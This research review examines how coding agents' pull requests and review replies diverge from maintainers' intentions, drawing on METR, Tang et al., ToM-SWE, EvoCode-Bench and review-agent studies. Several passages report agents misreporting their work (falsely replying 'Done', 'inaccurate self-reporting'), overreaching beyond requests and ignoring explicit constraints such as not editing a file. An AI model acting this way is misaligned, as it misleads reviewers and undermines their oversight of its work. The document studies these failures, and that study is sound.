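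Farrag (2026), in *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, found that 6.5 percent of 92,042 review comments on agents' pull requests named an existing function, file or other item outside the change. On a pull request to Arize-ai/phoenix, for example, the reviewer said the documentation should give more prominence to an existing asynchronous function because people used it more than the basic version. The method misses many such comments, so the true share is probably higher. The odds of such a comment rose by about 35 percent for each tenfold increase in the number of code files in the project. But Farrag found a similar pattern in human pull requests to the same repositories and no robust difference for agents, so learning what a large project already contains seems to be hard for any contributor.

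Agents submit duplicate pull requests when they don't know about work already under way. They aren't unusual in this. *Mind the Gap* (2026) examined 5,000 rejected pull requests from *forks*, the separate copies of a repository in which outside contributors usually work, and classed 24.6 percent as duplicated or superseded, almost the same share as among the rejected agent pull requests that Ehsani's team read. An agent can search a project's open pull requests in seconds, which should prevent some duplicates, but the search won't find a half-finished branch that exists only on a colleague's laptop.

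Maintainers also care about how easy the code will be to maintain after it is merged. FrontierCode includes an example from jsonschema, a C++ project. The maintainer asked for one new function, LOG_WARNING, to handle every warning message. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used it for the first line of a longer warning and sent the remaining lines directly to the error output. The program prints exactly the same text either way, but if someone later changes where LOG_WARNING sends its messages, the first line of each long warning will go to a different place from the rest. The maintainer made this a reason to refuse the patch. It could also count as a failure to follow instructions, since the request covered all warnings.

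Some evidence suggests that agents' pull requests leave more work for later. *Who Finishes the Job?* followed 6,774 merged agent pull requests and found that the odds of a later fix were 1.62 times those for human pull requests in the same repositories. The same agent made about 70 percent of the fixes, so the burden on people was smaller than that ratio suggests, though somebody still had to notice each problem. *Merged, Not Measured* found that small performance fixes that removed code were accepted more often than ones that added large new mechanisms. That would fit with maintainers considering upkeep, but nobody has tested whether changing a fix in this way affects its chances of acceptance.

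Finally, a change can be correct and wanted but still take more time to review than a volunteer is willing to give. One maintainer in Ehsani's study wrote, "This is a LOT to review, would really prefer smaller granular PRs". Ehsani's team classified this comment under unwanted features, although the maintainer objected only to the size. Nakashima and colleagues describe a contributor who closed a large agent-written pull request with an apology for its size.

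### Patches that pass the tests and still get refused

In March 2026, METR published a study that asked maintainers to make this kind of judgement. It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real GitHub issues that uses automated tests to decide whether a patch solves an issue. METR recruited four active maintainers of projects in the benchmark, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest. They reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 issues. The patches came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

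The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, in private copies of the repositories as they stood at the time of each issue. METR didn't tell them whether a person or a model had written each patch. They accepted the patch or requested changes, gave their main reason, and estimated how close it was to being mergeable.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged, and accepted only 68 percent of them. So even when a contributor knows the project well, the decision can depend on who reviews the patch and when. METR allowed for this by dividing the acceptance rate for AI patches by 68 percent. If maintainers accepted 34 percent of a model's patches, for example, its adjusted score would be 50 percent.

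METR treated any patch that failed the automated grader as one maintainers would refuse. To check this, it had maintainers review 31 such patches, covering 27 issues, and found only one issue where the grader had rejected a valid patch. The maintainers' acceptance rate was on average 24 points below the grader's pass rate after adjustment, with a standard error of 2.7 points, and 35 points below it without adjustment. Roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged. A gap remained even when METR counted as accepted any patch that a maintainer considered more than 80 percent of the way to a merge.

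Maintainers refused patches mainly because they didn't solve the core problem, broke other code, or had poor code quality, such as being wordy or ignoring the project's standards. Only the quality complaints are clearly about what a maintainer wants. A patch that passes the tests without fixing the bug usually contains an ordinary coding error that the tests missed, so the 24 points shouldn't all count as misjudging what maintainers want.

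The mix of reasons also varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also flagged more core failures among its test-passing patches. With Claude Opus 4, many patches went from failing the tests to having only quality problems. Claude Sonnet 4.5's improvement was mostly in quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on quality than Anthropic's models.

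METR's main caveat is that the agents had one attempt and received no feedback, while human developers normally revise after feedback. METR therefore doesn't claim to have found a fundamental limit on what the agents can do, and it thinks better prompting could resolve many of the complaints. This caveat is a strong reason not to conclude that half of the agents' work is useless, but it matters less here because the maintainer still has to review a rejected first attempt, even if the second is perfect.

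The study's design probably biased the result in both directions. METR asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which helped the agents. But some maintainers may have recognised human patches that their project had already merged, which would raise the baseline and widen the adjusted gap. The sample was also narrow, covering only three mature Python projects.

The models are also old, the newest dating from September 2025. METR saw weak signs that the maintainers' acceptance rate was improving 9.6 points a year more slowly than the grader's scores. That difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR included only models that were the best available on release.

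For FrontierCode, a more recent benchmark, more than 20 maintainers each spent over 40 hours per task preparing realistic work from their own projects, along with tests and written criteria. The task descriptions are about a third as long as SWE-Bench Pro's, and Lu and colleagues expect the agent to infer the maintainer's intent from the context a human contributor would have. A patch that fails any blocking criterion scores zero. In October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score on the second version, 45.5 percent, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8 percent and Grok 4.7 with 28.6 percent. A patch that meets every blocking criterion can still lose marks for style, so these scores are not the percentage of patches that could be merged.

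Cognition concludes that models still struggle to infer what users intend and to respect unstated constraints. The company sells Devin and builds the benchmark, and Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, which covers an earlier version, takes its results from Cognition's leaderboard, so it doesn't independently confirm them. FrontierCode may also set a higher standard than an ordinary merge requires. In 80 percent of the second version's tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project originally accepted. FrontierCode is still good evidence that the problem persists in models newer than those METR tested, but it doesn't show how much smaller the problem has become.

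### What developers correct in live sessions

Tang and colleagues studied 20,574 sessions from 1,639 repositories, recorded between September 2024 and April 2026. About 60 percent took place in code editors and the rest at the command line. The team used GPT-5.4 to read each session as a whole and record an episode of misalignment only where the developer visibly corrected the agent or objected. A second pass discarded episodes that the conversation didn't support, leaving 16,118 of 29,896. Two experts checked 200 of these and judged 93 percent genuine.

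This method misses cases where the developer undid the agent's work without saying so or never noticed the mistake. But it doesn't rely on a model to decide what the developer should have minded. The team found seven forms of misalignment, and one episode can have more than one.

| Form | What the agent did | All sessions | Editor | Command line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint violation | Broke an explicit constraint | 38.3% | 32.3% | 49.5% |
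| Misread intent | Acted on a wrong reading of the request | 27.0% | 28.4% | 24.3% |
| Inaccurate self-reporting | Misreported the status of its work | 22.6% | 20.4% | 26.7% |
| Faulty implementation | Wrote incorrect code | 17.8% | 22.9% | 8.5% |
| Wrong diagnosis | Misunderstood the code or system | 11.6% | 12.8% | 9.3% |
| Overreach | Went beyond the request | 10.2% | 11.5% | 7.8% |
| Execution error | Ran malformed commands | 2.9% | 2.1% | 4.3% |

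Among the cases that developers complained about, agents broke stated constraints more often than they misread intentions. Part of that difference may come from relying on complaints. A developer who has just written "don't touch this file" will notice and object if the agent edits it, as Tang and colleagues point out, while a slightly wrong interpretation may seem easier to fix by hand than to complain about.

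The causes also differ. GPT-5.4 attributed 73.7 percent of constraint violations to the agent not following an instruction it had clearly received. It attributed only 44.1 percent of misread-intent episodes to a gap or ambiguity in the request. The most common cause it gave for wrong diagnoses was the agent acting before gathering enough information. These attributions are rough, because the two human annotators agreed with each other on the cause only 65 percent of the time. About 39 percent of overreach episodes also involved a misread intention, as with the landscape slide.

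Between February 2025 and April 2026, the number of episodes per developer message fell. Wrong diagnoses, faulty code and overreach made up a smaller share of episodes over time, while constraint violations and false status reports made up a larger share. The share for misread intent also fell in the pooled data, but it showed no significant trend within either editor or command-line sessions. The apparent fall probably reflects the growing number of command-line sessions, where misread intent is less common. The same shift may explain part of the overall improvement, since command-line sessions had 0.051 episodes per message, compared with 0.132 in editor sessions. Misread intent probably became rarer along with most other failures, but no faster than the rest.

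Nearly all of this happened while a developer was working with the agent directly. The same kinds of failure should occur in pull requests, since an agent can take "paginate" to mean infinite scroll in either setting. But the rates don't carry over, because in a pull request the mismatch may go unnoticed until the agent has finished the feature and written a description and tests to match.

In 90.5 percent of episodes, the only harm was lost effort and trust. The developer who started the agent bears that harm in a live session, but much of it falls on the reviewer in a pull request. The agent may also need the reviewer to object before it corrects a problem. Only 9.3 percent of episodes had a visible resolution. In 91.5 percent of those, the agent corrected the problem after the developer pushed back, and in 3 percent it did so unprompted.

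### ToM-SWE and memory of the user

Misalignment often continued from one session to the next. When a session had at least one episode of misalignment, the next session in the same repository did too 51.9 percent of the time, compared with 33.6 percent after a session without any. One reason may be that some repositories have harder tasks or developers who complain more. An agent that forgets what it learned about a developer is also likely to repeat its mistakes, and giving it a memory of that developer might help.

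Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this with a second agent in *ToM-SWE*. "ToM" stands for *theory of mind*, the ability to work out what someone else wants or believes. The first agent writes the code and has two extra tools. With one, it can send a question and the record of the current session to the second agent. That agent already has a profile of the user, can search earlier sessions for more detail, and replies with a suggestion, such as keeping the edit minimal. At the end of the session, the coding agent uses the other tool to trigger an update of the memory, which contains the full record of every session, an analysis of each one, and an overall profile of the user's habits and preferences.

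To test the system, the team turned 500 SWE-bench issues into vague requests and had GPT-5 play the users, following 15 profiles drawn from 453 real sessions. Each simulated user knew the complete issue, but a terse one might answer only one question, or refuse to answer if the agent asked too many at once. Using Claude Sonnet 4, the agent solved 59.7 percent of the tasks with the second agent's help and 18.1 percent without it. (The paper's introduction gives 57.4 and 13.5 percent.) On a benchmark with vague issues but no user histories, the improvement was smaller, from 51.9 to 63.4 percent.

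Much of the threefold gain in bugs fixed probably comes from the agent learning how to get answers out of a particular simulated person. The past sessions came from the developers' other work, so they couldn't supply the missing details of a SWE-bench issue. The tests check only whether the patch solves the issue, so it isn't obvious why knowing someone's preferences would help so much. Agents need to be able to get answers from people, but that skill is narrower than working out what a person wants.

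When the coding agent could search the records of past sessions directly, without a second agent, its success rate with Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from 18.7 to 14.4 percent.

The team also ran a three-week field study in which 17 professional developers used the system in their daily work. Over 209 sessions it made 174 suggestions. The developers accepted 74.1 percent unchanged and 12.1 percent with changes, which together give the paper's 86 percent success rate. Acceptance was lower when the request was extremely vague, which is when help would be most valuable. The study had no control group, and Zhou and colleagues make no claim about productivity. A suggestion can also match a developer's taste and still lead to a change that a project's maintainers refuse.

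Simulated users are a weak substitute for people. They reply immediately, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that simulated users tend to know too much and be too compliant. In this study they sometimes gave high satisfaction scores to work that had failed its tests, at a rate of 21.5 percent with the second agent and 8.8 percent without it. The team examined 44 of these cases and found that the simulated users were rewarding careful investigation and clear communication, which a maintainer may also value but which don't make failing code fit to merge.

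ToM-SWE has a more basic limit for pull requests because it models the agent's own user. A maintainer who has never used the agent has no sessions to learn from. The closest equivalent would be a record of what the project's maintainers had said in past reviews, much of which is public.

### Asking when the answer may take a day

Suppose an agent is 70 percent sure which kind of pagination a maintainer wants, and the maintainer takes a day to answer a question or review a change. Asking adds a day, while guessing adds a day only if the guess is wrong, or about 0.3 days on average. If delay were all that mattered, the agent should guess no matter how unsure it was.

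Counting the maintainer's time changes the result. If a question takes two minutes to answer, a wrong change takes 30 minutes to read, and the agent guesses wrong 30 percent of the time, guessing takes an average of nine minutes of the maintainer's time. With these invented but plausible figures, asking saves the maintainer time whenever the chance of a wrong guess is above about 7 percent. An agent that tries to finish its operator's task quickly will therefore guess far more often than a maintainer would like.

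Current agents seem to ask too few clarifying questions when the choice is left to them. *CONTRA* (2026) starts from the finding that models often miss necessary questions in this situation, and it presents a method that looks for questions whose answers would change how the program behaves. In tests with models including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the method did better than the other questioning methods it was compared with. With the same model, it also found more of the necessary questions than the Claude Code and OpenHands harnesses did.

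A vague question can be worse than none. *ClarEval* (2026), a benchmark of how well coding agents clarify ambiguous requests, found that some agents notice a problem but ask something like "Can you provide more details?" In a pull request, such a question can take up a day without getting a useful answer.

How an agent sequences its questions also matters more when replies are slow. In *SWE-Clar* (2026), an agent questions a simulated client before it starts to build, and it can use each reply to choose the next question. Five such rounds with a maintainer could take a week. *Asking What Matters* (2026) studied a setup closer to a pull request, where the agent asks its questions in a single turn before it begins. It examined which missing information mattered most to success and whether users could answer the questions. It also found that extra questions can waste the user's effort without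 improving the result, because irrelevant answers offset whatever the agent gains. This favours one short batch of questions that the person can probably answer.

The agent can also state an assumption and carry on. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of AI research agents, treats this as a separate response to an unclear request, alongside asking a question and not noticing the problem. *ClarEval* counts "I will assume the data is sorted" as a failure to clarify, which is reasonable when a user is waiting to reply. When an answer takes a day, stating an assumption is often better, provided it is at the top of the pull request, where a reviewer can reject it before reading any code. This helps much less if the pull request already changes 2,000 lines, because the agent has done the work and the operator will want to defend it.

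Waiting for a maintainer's answer is most worthwhile when the project's code and discussions don't contain it and a wrong guess would produce a change that is large or hard to undo. This is usually the case when the agent doesn't know whether the maintainers want a feature at all. The agent probably doesn't need to wait to learn how the meme site should paginate, because page buttons and infinite scroll both need the server to send the memes in batches. It could submit that part first and ask in the description how visitors should reach the next batch. The maintainer could then review the code and answer the question at the same time.

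## Misunderstandings in code review

An agent *misreads feedback* when a reviewer comments on its change and its next revision or reply doesn't address what the comment meant. This can happen even when a maintainer is answering the agent's own question, such as one about page buttons and infinite scroll. If an agent falls back on default settings for an empty configuration file and nobody has told it what to do, it has only guessed wrong. It misreads feedback if a reviewer then explains why the program should stop with an error and the agent still gets it wrong.

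In a review thread, a misunderstanding can look much like other failures. The agent may understand a comment but make a coding error while carrying it out, or it may understand and not comply. Devin possibly did the latter when it edited a file that a maintainer had told it not to edit. A rough test is whether a clearer comment would have helped. "Don't edit this file" needs little clarification, but "this hides mistakes" leaves the agent to work out what to do. An agent that never responds hasn't shown what it understood, so its silence is a separate problem.

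Ehsani et al. attributed nine rejected pull requests to ignored or misunderstood instructions. These are probably a small share of all such failures, since a reviewer can often repeat a request until the agent gets it right instead of rejecting the pull request.

### Forms of misreading

The table uses invented comments on the empty-file change to show five forms that this failure takes.

| Form | The reviewer's comment | What the agent does |
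|---|---|---|
| Fixing only the line commented on | "This should stop with an error" | Changes that line and leaves the same fallback in the next function |
| Treating a question as an order | "Why do we need these defaults?" | Deletes the defaults, which other code uses |
| Satisfying the words but leaving the cause | "Show a clear error here" | Prints an error and carries on with the default settings |
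| Undoing an earlier fix | "Can you shorten this function?" | Removes the empty-file check it added in the last round |
| Reporting a change it didn't make | "Please add a test" | Replies "Done" without adding one |

An agent that falsely replies "Done" may have understood the comment perfectly. The table still includes these replies because they make the thread look settled, and the reviewer has to reread the code to find out that it isn't.

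Reviewers' questions can be hard to interpret because people use them both to get information and to ask for changes. *Understanding Code Understandability Improvements in Code Reviews* (2024), a study of ordinary reviews, quotes a reviewer who wrote only "wrong indent?" Any colleague would take that as a request to fix the indentation. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei et al., 2026) quotes another who asked "Why are we removing the MockTokenCredential in playback?" That reviewer may have wanted an explanation or the credential back. When the intent is unclear, the agent can answer the question and offer to make the change, so the reviewer only has to write one short reply.

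Reviewers seem to question agents less than they question people. In Zhong and colleagues' data, about 43 percent of human reviewers' comments on human-written code contained a question, compared with about 23 percent of their comments on agents' code. Comments that made a suggestion without asking anything or pointing out a weakness made up 11.7 percent of those on human-written code and 32.6 percent of those on agents' code. Perhaps reviewers have learned to give agents direct instructions, or see little point in asking them for reasons. Direct instructions are easier to follow, but they may leave out the reason for a change, and without it an agent can't easily tell which other lines need the same fix.

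Alenezi (2026), in *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution*, gives an example of a bug that is partly fixed, then fully fixed, then partly reintroduced. A reviewer notices that a function for reading quantities accepts −3, although it should accept only positive numbers. The pull request's author reformats the code, which makes the comment outdated but doesn't change the function's behavior. The next revision rejects negative numbers but still accepts zero. A third moves the check into a helper function and correctly rejects zero as well, but a later edit to the helper allows zero again. A test that uses only the reviewer's example, −3, would pass from the partial fix onwards, even when the function accepts zero.

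Alenezi also tested a rule that marks a comment as resolved once the line it refers to has changed. In 441 artificial cases, the rule reported the problem as fixed in 72.9 percent of the revisions where it was still present. The cases deliberately included partial repairs and relapses, so the figure doesn't measure how often this happens in real projects. The result is still a good reason not to treat a resolved thread as proof that the agent understood the comment.

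### The dotnet/runtime thread of May 2025

One of the best-known misreadings happened in dotnet/runtime, a public Microsoft repository, in the month GitHub launched Copilot coding agent. LeadDev's *Is GitHub's coding agent your newest junior dev?* (2025) describes the thread, which concerned a bug in regular expressions (patterns for searching text). With one pattern, the code looked past the end of the text, so the program crashed with an index error instead of reporting no match.

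Copilot's patch added a check that stopped the code from going past the end. This treated the symptom without explaining how the code had got there. At this point, the agent had diagnosed the problem only superficially, but it hadn't yet misunderstood anyone.

Stephen Toub, a .NET developer at Microsoft, then asked the agent to think about the underlying problem. According to LeadDev, the agent answered but didn't go on to implement a deeper fix. Toub presumably wanted a different patch, so the agent had treated a request for work as a request for information.

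The agent also wrote tests for its check. Such tests can pass as long as the check works, even if the original fault is still there. They also gave Toub more to review, and he had to ask the agent to fix problems with them too. David Colwell, a vice president at the software testing company Tricentis, compared the patch to putting a gate across one path into a garden when a cat can use ten others.

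The team closed the pull request without merging it. Toub commented that the agent hadn't managed to configure access to the dependencies it needed to build and test the code. This is less clearly a misreading, then, because it is hard to trace a fault through code that won't run, and a guard at the point of the crash may be about the best anyone could do without running it. Still, a good human contributor would have told Toub about the build problem before writing more tests.

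This case dates from just after the agent became public, and a ten-month record from the same repository is much better evidence of how Copilot performs there. The thread is useful mainly because each step is visible.

### What reviewers ask agents to change

In *Understanding Dominant Themes in Reviewing Agentic AI-authored Code*, Haider and Zimmermann (2026) studied 19,450 comments that reviewers left on specific lines in 3,177 pull requests from AIDev. They had a small language model, Gemma 3 12B, assign each comment one of 12 themes, and it produced usable labels for 19,007 of them.

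| Theme | Share of comments |
|---|---|
| Functionality and logic | 38.5% |
| Restructuring and removing redundant code | 14% |
| Documentation | 11.4% |
| Style and formatting | 10.3% |
| Undoing or restoring something | 10% |

Tests accounted for about 5 percent, and each of the remaining themes, including security and performance, made up less than 4 percent. The model chose the same label as a human annotator for 78.6 percent of 571 comments, so small differences between themes don't mean much.

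The "undo" comments, which ask to revert a change, restore a file or leave something as it was, are the most relevant to misreading. One in ten comments is a high share for such requests, and it suggests that agents often change more than reviewers want. However, the label covers both changes that went too far from the start and bad responses to earlier comments. Undo comments were somewhat more common in rejected pull requests, but the difference could be due to chance.

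Documentation comments made up 13.0 percent of comments on accepted pull requests and 10.1 percent on rejected ones. Haider and Zimmermann suggest that reviewers are willing to spend time polishing a change whose logic is already sound. That seems right, so a long list of small requests can be a good sign for the agent.

More seriously, many of these "reviewers" may not have been people. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) counted 39,122 review comments in the same subset of AIDev and found that agents had written 71.6 percent of them. Some of the agents' comments were presumably replies from the agent that wrote the code. Haider and Zimmermann do not mention removing bot comments, so their themes may largely describe what automated reviewers ask for.

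Farrag's October 2026 study looked at review comments that name existing code outside the change, excluding comments from bots and from the pull request's own author. An agent can easily answer such comments too narrowly. If a reviewer points to an existing function that does the same job, the agent has to read that function first, not just edit the line under the comment. Exploratory results suggest that these comments become more common mainly as a project grows from about 300 code files to about 3,000. Beyond that size, the trend is uncertain.

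### How long the exchange takes

Zhong and colleagues conducted the largest study of these exchanges, collecting 278,790 line-by-line review conversations from 300 GitHub projects between 2022 and November 2025. In 6,519 of them, a person reviewed an agent's code. These conversations were 11.8 percent longer than those in which people reviewed human-written code.

The 11.8 percent increase in "rounds" reported in the paper is an increase in the number of comments per conversation. Conversations about human-written code averaged 1.76 comments, so those about agents' code averaged about 1.97, or roughly one extra comment for every five conversations. That adds real work across thousands of pull requests, but a reviewer would hardly notice it in one.

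The study also found that 47.6 percent of conversations about human-written code led to a related code change without any exchange with an agent, compared with 17.5 percent of those about agents' code. But about two thirds of the conversations about agents' code continued after the reviewer's first turn, usually because the agent replied. Of the third that ended there, roughly half led to a related change, which is close to the human figure. The study counted only merged changes, which lowers the figure for agents whose pull requests are rejected more often.

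Some threads are also much longer than the average. On a pull request to Agoric's agoric-sdk repository, a reviewer asked an agent to move some of the changes to a separate pull request. The agent said it would revert them and create the new pull request. When the reviewer asked where it was, the agent replied that it couldn't create pull requests directly. The conversation ran to 16 turns, and the reviewer eventually asked the agent to say what it couldn't do before offering to do it. The agent had interpreted the request correctly but offered something its tools didn't allow, so a clearer comment from the reviewer would not have helped.

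More comments don't necessarily mean a slower merge. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues found that merged pull requests from each of the five agents they studied were merged faster on average than human ones, although four of the agents drew more comments than humans did. They suggest that agents' changes may be narrower and so quicker to assess. Codex had the fastest merges and the fewest comments, which would also fit with operators merging their own agent's work after little or no discussion. In Rahman and colleagues' count, Copilot drew the most comments of any agent, with an average of 1.31 from humans and 1.25 from bots per pull request.

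Comment counts don't measure how a misreading affects the reviewer's patience. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries about reviewing AI-written pull requests. Their willingness to put effort into a review depended partly on whether the contributor responded to feedback and would take responsibility for the code afterwards. An agent that replies within minutes but misunderstands the feedback may do badly on both.

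### Losing track of earlier requirements

By the fifth round of comments, an agent has to meet the latest request without breaking what it did for the first four. *EVOCODE-BENCH* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 26 tasks of 5 to 15 rounds each, 227 rounds in total. In each round, the user adds features, corrects earlier behaviour or makes a request that conflicts with an earlier one. The agent keeps the same files and session throughout. After each round, automatic tests check the new request and every earlier one still in force, and the run ends at the first failure. Agents get four attempts, and a round counts as passed if any attempt passes it.

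Across 13 agents, the pass rate fell from 46.7 percent in round one to 26.9 percent in round three and 21.3 percent in round five. Part of this fall comes from the scoring, because a run that fails in round two also scores zero in round five. An agent that started at 46.7 percent and had a constant 82 percent chance of passing each later round would show almost the same decline without losing track of anything.

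The benchmark therefore needs a second test to distinguish losing track from being unable to write the code. The team set each round again as a single task, starting from files that contained a correct solution to all the earlier rounds. If an agent fails round five when it builds on its own work but passes when it builds on the correct solution, it was able to write the code for that round, and the failure probably came from what it had built or overlooked earlier.

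Agents could solve 57 percent of their failed rounds this way. Some of these successes must be luck, since an agent that fails a task may pass it on another try. In round one, where there is no earlier work and both tests start from the same files, agents solved only 15 percent of failed rounds, which gives an idea of how much is luck. In round seven, they solved 59 percent. This is fairly strong evidence that earlier work causes many of the later failures, although rounds that an agent never reached also score zero and may inflate the round seven figure.

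Models also rank differently when they have to keep a project working than when they carry out a single request. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score on single rounds, at 78.9 percent, but came third when it had to build on its own work. It scored 44.0 percent there, behind Claude Opus 4.7 at 54.0 percent and GPT-5.5 at 52.4 percent. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models.

Agents handled corrections worse than additions. In the early rounds, they passed 43.2 percent of rounds that extended the program, 31.9 percent of those that corrected earlier behaviour and 25.0 percent of those that conflicted with an earlier request. This matters for code review because many review comments are corrections. The weakest agents mostly failed early, before there was much to keep track of. The best agents lasted longer, and in later rounds 18.2 percent of their failures were regressions,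 where a new edit broke something that used to work.

Each round of review on a pull request often starts a new session, so the agent forgets more but also loses any confusion from the last session. Writing requirements down in the repository might help whether the problem is forgetting or confusion. Agents averaged 50.1 percent on the four tasks that kept requirements in project files and about 21 percent on the others, but with only four such tasks, the difference may have another cause.

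### Benchmarks that use review comments

*OmniCode* (Sonwane, Tu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing how agents respond to a reviewer's criticism of existing code. The agent receives a description of a bug, a plausible but wrong patch, and a review of the patch, and must correct the patch so that it passes the project's tests. EvoCode-Bench gives agents new requirements instead.

| Language | Best score when responding to a review | Best score when fixing a bug from scratch |
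|---|---|---|
| Python | 67.9% | 68.9% |
| Java | 44.3% | 31.2% |
| C++ | 22.7% | 19.6% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had both of the best Python scores, and DeepSeek-V3.1 had the others. Surprisingly, a review made little difference in Python and C++, even though each one explained how to repair the patch. This may be because the agent also had to make sense of someone else's wrong patch, which roughly offset the benefit of the advice.

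Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote the reviews after seeing the correct solution and being asked for instructions on fixing the patch. An agent that does well on such reviews could still misunderstand a short comment from a human reviewer, such as "wrong indent?"

*CodeReviewQA* (2025) uses real review comments, which it describes as often ambiguous because developers rely on shared knowledge. For each comment, models complete three multiple-choice tasks and write the corrected code. The multiple-choice answers show whether a model that wrote the wrong code misread the reviewer or understood the comment but failed to implement it. The benchmark tests 72 models without an agent's tools, so it can't show whether an agent would have understood the comment after looking around the repository.

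### When the agent is the reviewer

Misunderstandings also occur when the agent is the reviewer. Tools such as CodeRabbit comment on pull requests automatically, and a developer then has to decide whether each comment is worth acting on. The developer usually knows much more than the agent about what the code is for.

*Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (Lin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) covers developers' replies to 31,073 CodeRabbit comments from 239 repositories, up to September 2025. Developers rejected the suggestion in 56.3 percent of cases and accepted it in 36.4 percent. The other 7.3 percent started a discussion between people.

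CodeRabbit had posted 332,693 comments on those projects, and the study kept only the 9 percent that received a reply. Developers who disagree with a comment have more reason to reply than those who agree, who can just push the fix. The true rejection rate may be lower as a result, though many developers probably also ignored bad comments. The share of accepted suggestions rose by about half a percentage point a month.

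Lin's team also sorted the rejections by cause, mostly with GPT-5.1.

| Reason for rejection | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The problem didn't exist | 43.3% | CodeRabbit warned of an endless loop that the server already prevented |
| The developer had chosen a compromise | 23.7% | It asked for error handling in a prototype |
| The developer preferred another style | 18.3% | It offered to shorten tests that the developer found readable |
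| The suggestion was out of scope | 10.0% | It questioned the styling in a pull request meant only to restructure a component |
| Someone had already dealt with it | 4.7% | It raised a dependency problem that already had its own issue |

Lin and colleagues count out-of-scope suggestions as invalid, along with false alarms and redundant suggestions. But an agent that makes an out-of-scope suggestion has misjudged what the developer is trying to do, much as it has when it asks for error handling in a prototype. If out-of-scope suggestions are counted as misjudgments of this kind, 52 percent of the rejections came from not knowing the developer's intentions, and 43 percent from being wrong about the code.

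Developers gave similar reasons for rejecting other agents' suggestions. Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, examined 54,713 review comments by Copilot, Cursor and Codex in 341 Python repositories. They read 470 discussions of unresolved comments, in which developers most often explained that the suggestion was wrong or that they had designed the code that way on purpose.

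Only about 29 percent of the comments in that study stayed unresolved, but this figure may overstate how useful these agents are compared with CodeRabbit, because a developer can mark a thread as resolved without changing anything. Zhong and colleagues counted a suggested edit as adopted only if it reached the merged code. By that stricter measure, projects adopted 16.6 percent of agents' suggestions and 56.5 percent of human reviewers'.

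Review agents also miss things that people notice. In *Code Review Agent Benchmark*, Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026) turned real reviewers' comments into tests. They gave the same pull requests to four review agents, including Claude Code and Codex, and had a coding agent revise the code to follow their advice. Together, the four agents' reviews led to code that passed the tests for only about 40 percent of the problems. The coding agent may have caused some of the failures by misreading good advice. In *SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026), eight leading models saw only the changed lines and found 15 to 31 percent of the issues that people had raised.

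One of Zhang's examples closely resembles the dotnet/runtime thread. A change to PostHog's code limited a text field to 200 characters, and a human reviewer asked for a field type that wouldn't run out of space. Claude Code flagged the same limit but suggested raising it to 400 or documenting it. Review agents, like coding agents, can evidently treat a symptom instead of its cause.

When one agent reviews another's code, both can make mistakes at once. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, call this closed-loop AI review, although people may also be involved. If CodeRabbit suggests adding error handling to a prototype or a guard against an endless loop that can't happen, a developer can dismiss the suggestion in one sentence, but a coding agent that treats every comment as an order would implement it. *Autonomous Code Review* (2026) tested a safer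 arrangement, in which a model from another company reviewed each patch and the model that wrote it decided what to accept. Across 12 issues, the review never changed whether the patch passed the hidden tests. Twelve issues are too few to rule out a benefit, and the tests wouldn't have shown whether the review made the code easier to maintain.

Coding agents and review agents both misunderstand developers partly because they don't know the developers' reasons. Review agents also make factual errors, and many of their rejected comments describe faults that don't exist. These errors may be becoming less common. Among CodeRabbit's rejected comments, the share that were invalid fell by about 0.3 percentage points a month, while the share that clashed with developers' choices rose by the same amount. Because the two shares must add up to 100 percent, the rise doesn't mean that CodeRabbit got worse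 at judging what developers wanted.

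## Breaking a project's contribution rules

A *contribution rule* is a written requirement for anyone who submits changes to a project. Maintainers can refuse an agent's pull request for breaking one, even if the code is what they wanted and the agent answered every review comment correctly. For example, the commit message may have the wrong form, or the project may not accept AI-written code at all.

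Projects also have unwritten conventions, such as numbered pages on the meme site, and people can reasonably disagree about whether an agent should have noticed one. An agent has much less excuse for breaking a rule written in the contributing guide, and researchers can check whether the agent followed the rule without asking maintainers for an opinion.

An agent may break a rule because it never found the rule, because it found the rule but misapplied it, or because it knew what the rule required and broke it anyway. For example, *Committing code*, a page in the documentation for the web framework Django, requires a commit message to begin with "Fixed #" and the ticket number if the commit closes a ticket, and to include "Refs #" if the commit only relates to one. An agent misapplies this rule if it has read the page but writes "Fixed" on a partial repair. Django's tracker then closes the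 ticket automatically, so the bug drops off the list while users still have it.

### Where projects keep their rules

By convention, a project keeps its instructions for contributors in CONTRIBUTING.md. The project may also have a pull-request template, which GitHub copies into the description of each new pull request, and an AGENTS.md file with instructions for coding agents. Harnesses typically load AGENTS.md, or a vendor's equivalent such as CLAUDE.md, at the start of a session, but an agent has to decide to open CONTRIBUTING.md.

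Most projects with rules about AI put them in the contributing guide, which agents have to look for. Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, searched the 2,000 most popular active repositories on GitHub and found 245 with a policy on AI contributions. The policy was in the contributing guide in 228 of them, in a dedicated file in 33 and in an agent instruction file in 34; some repositories used more than one. The count for instruction files is probably too low, because the team considered only instruction files containing the word "policy".

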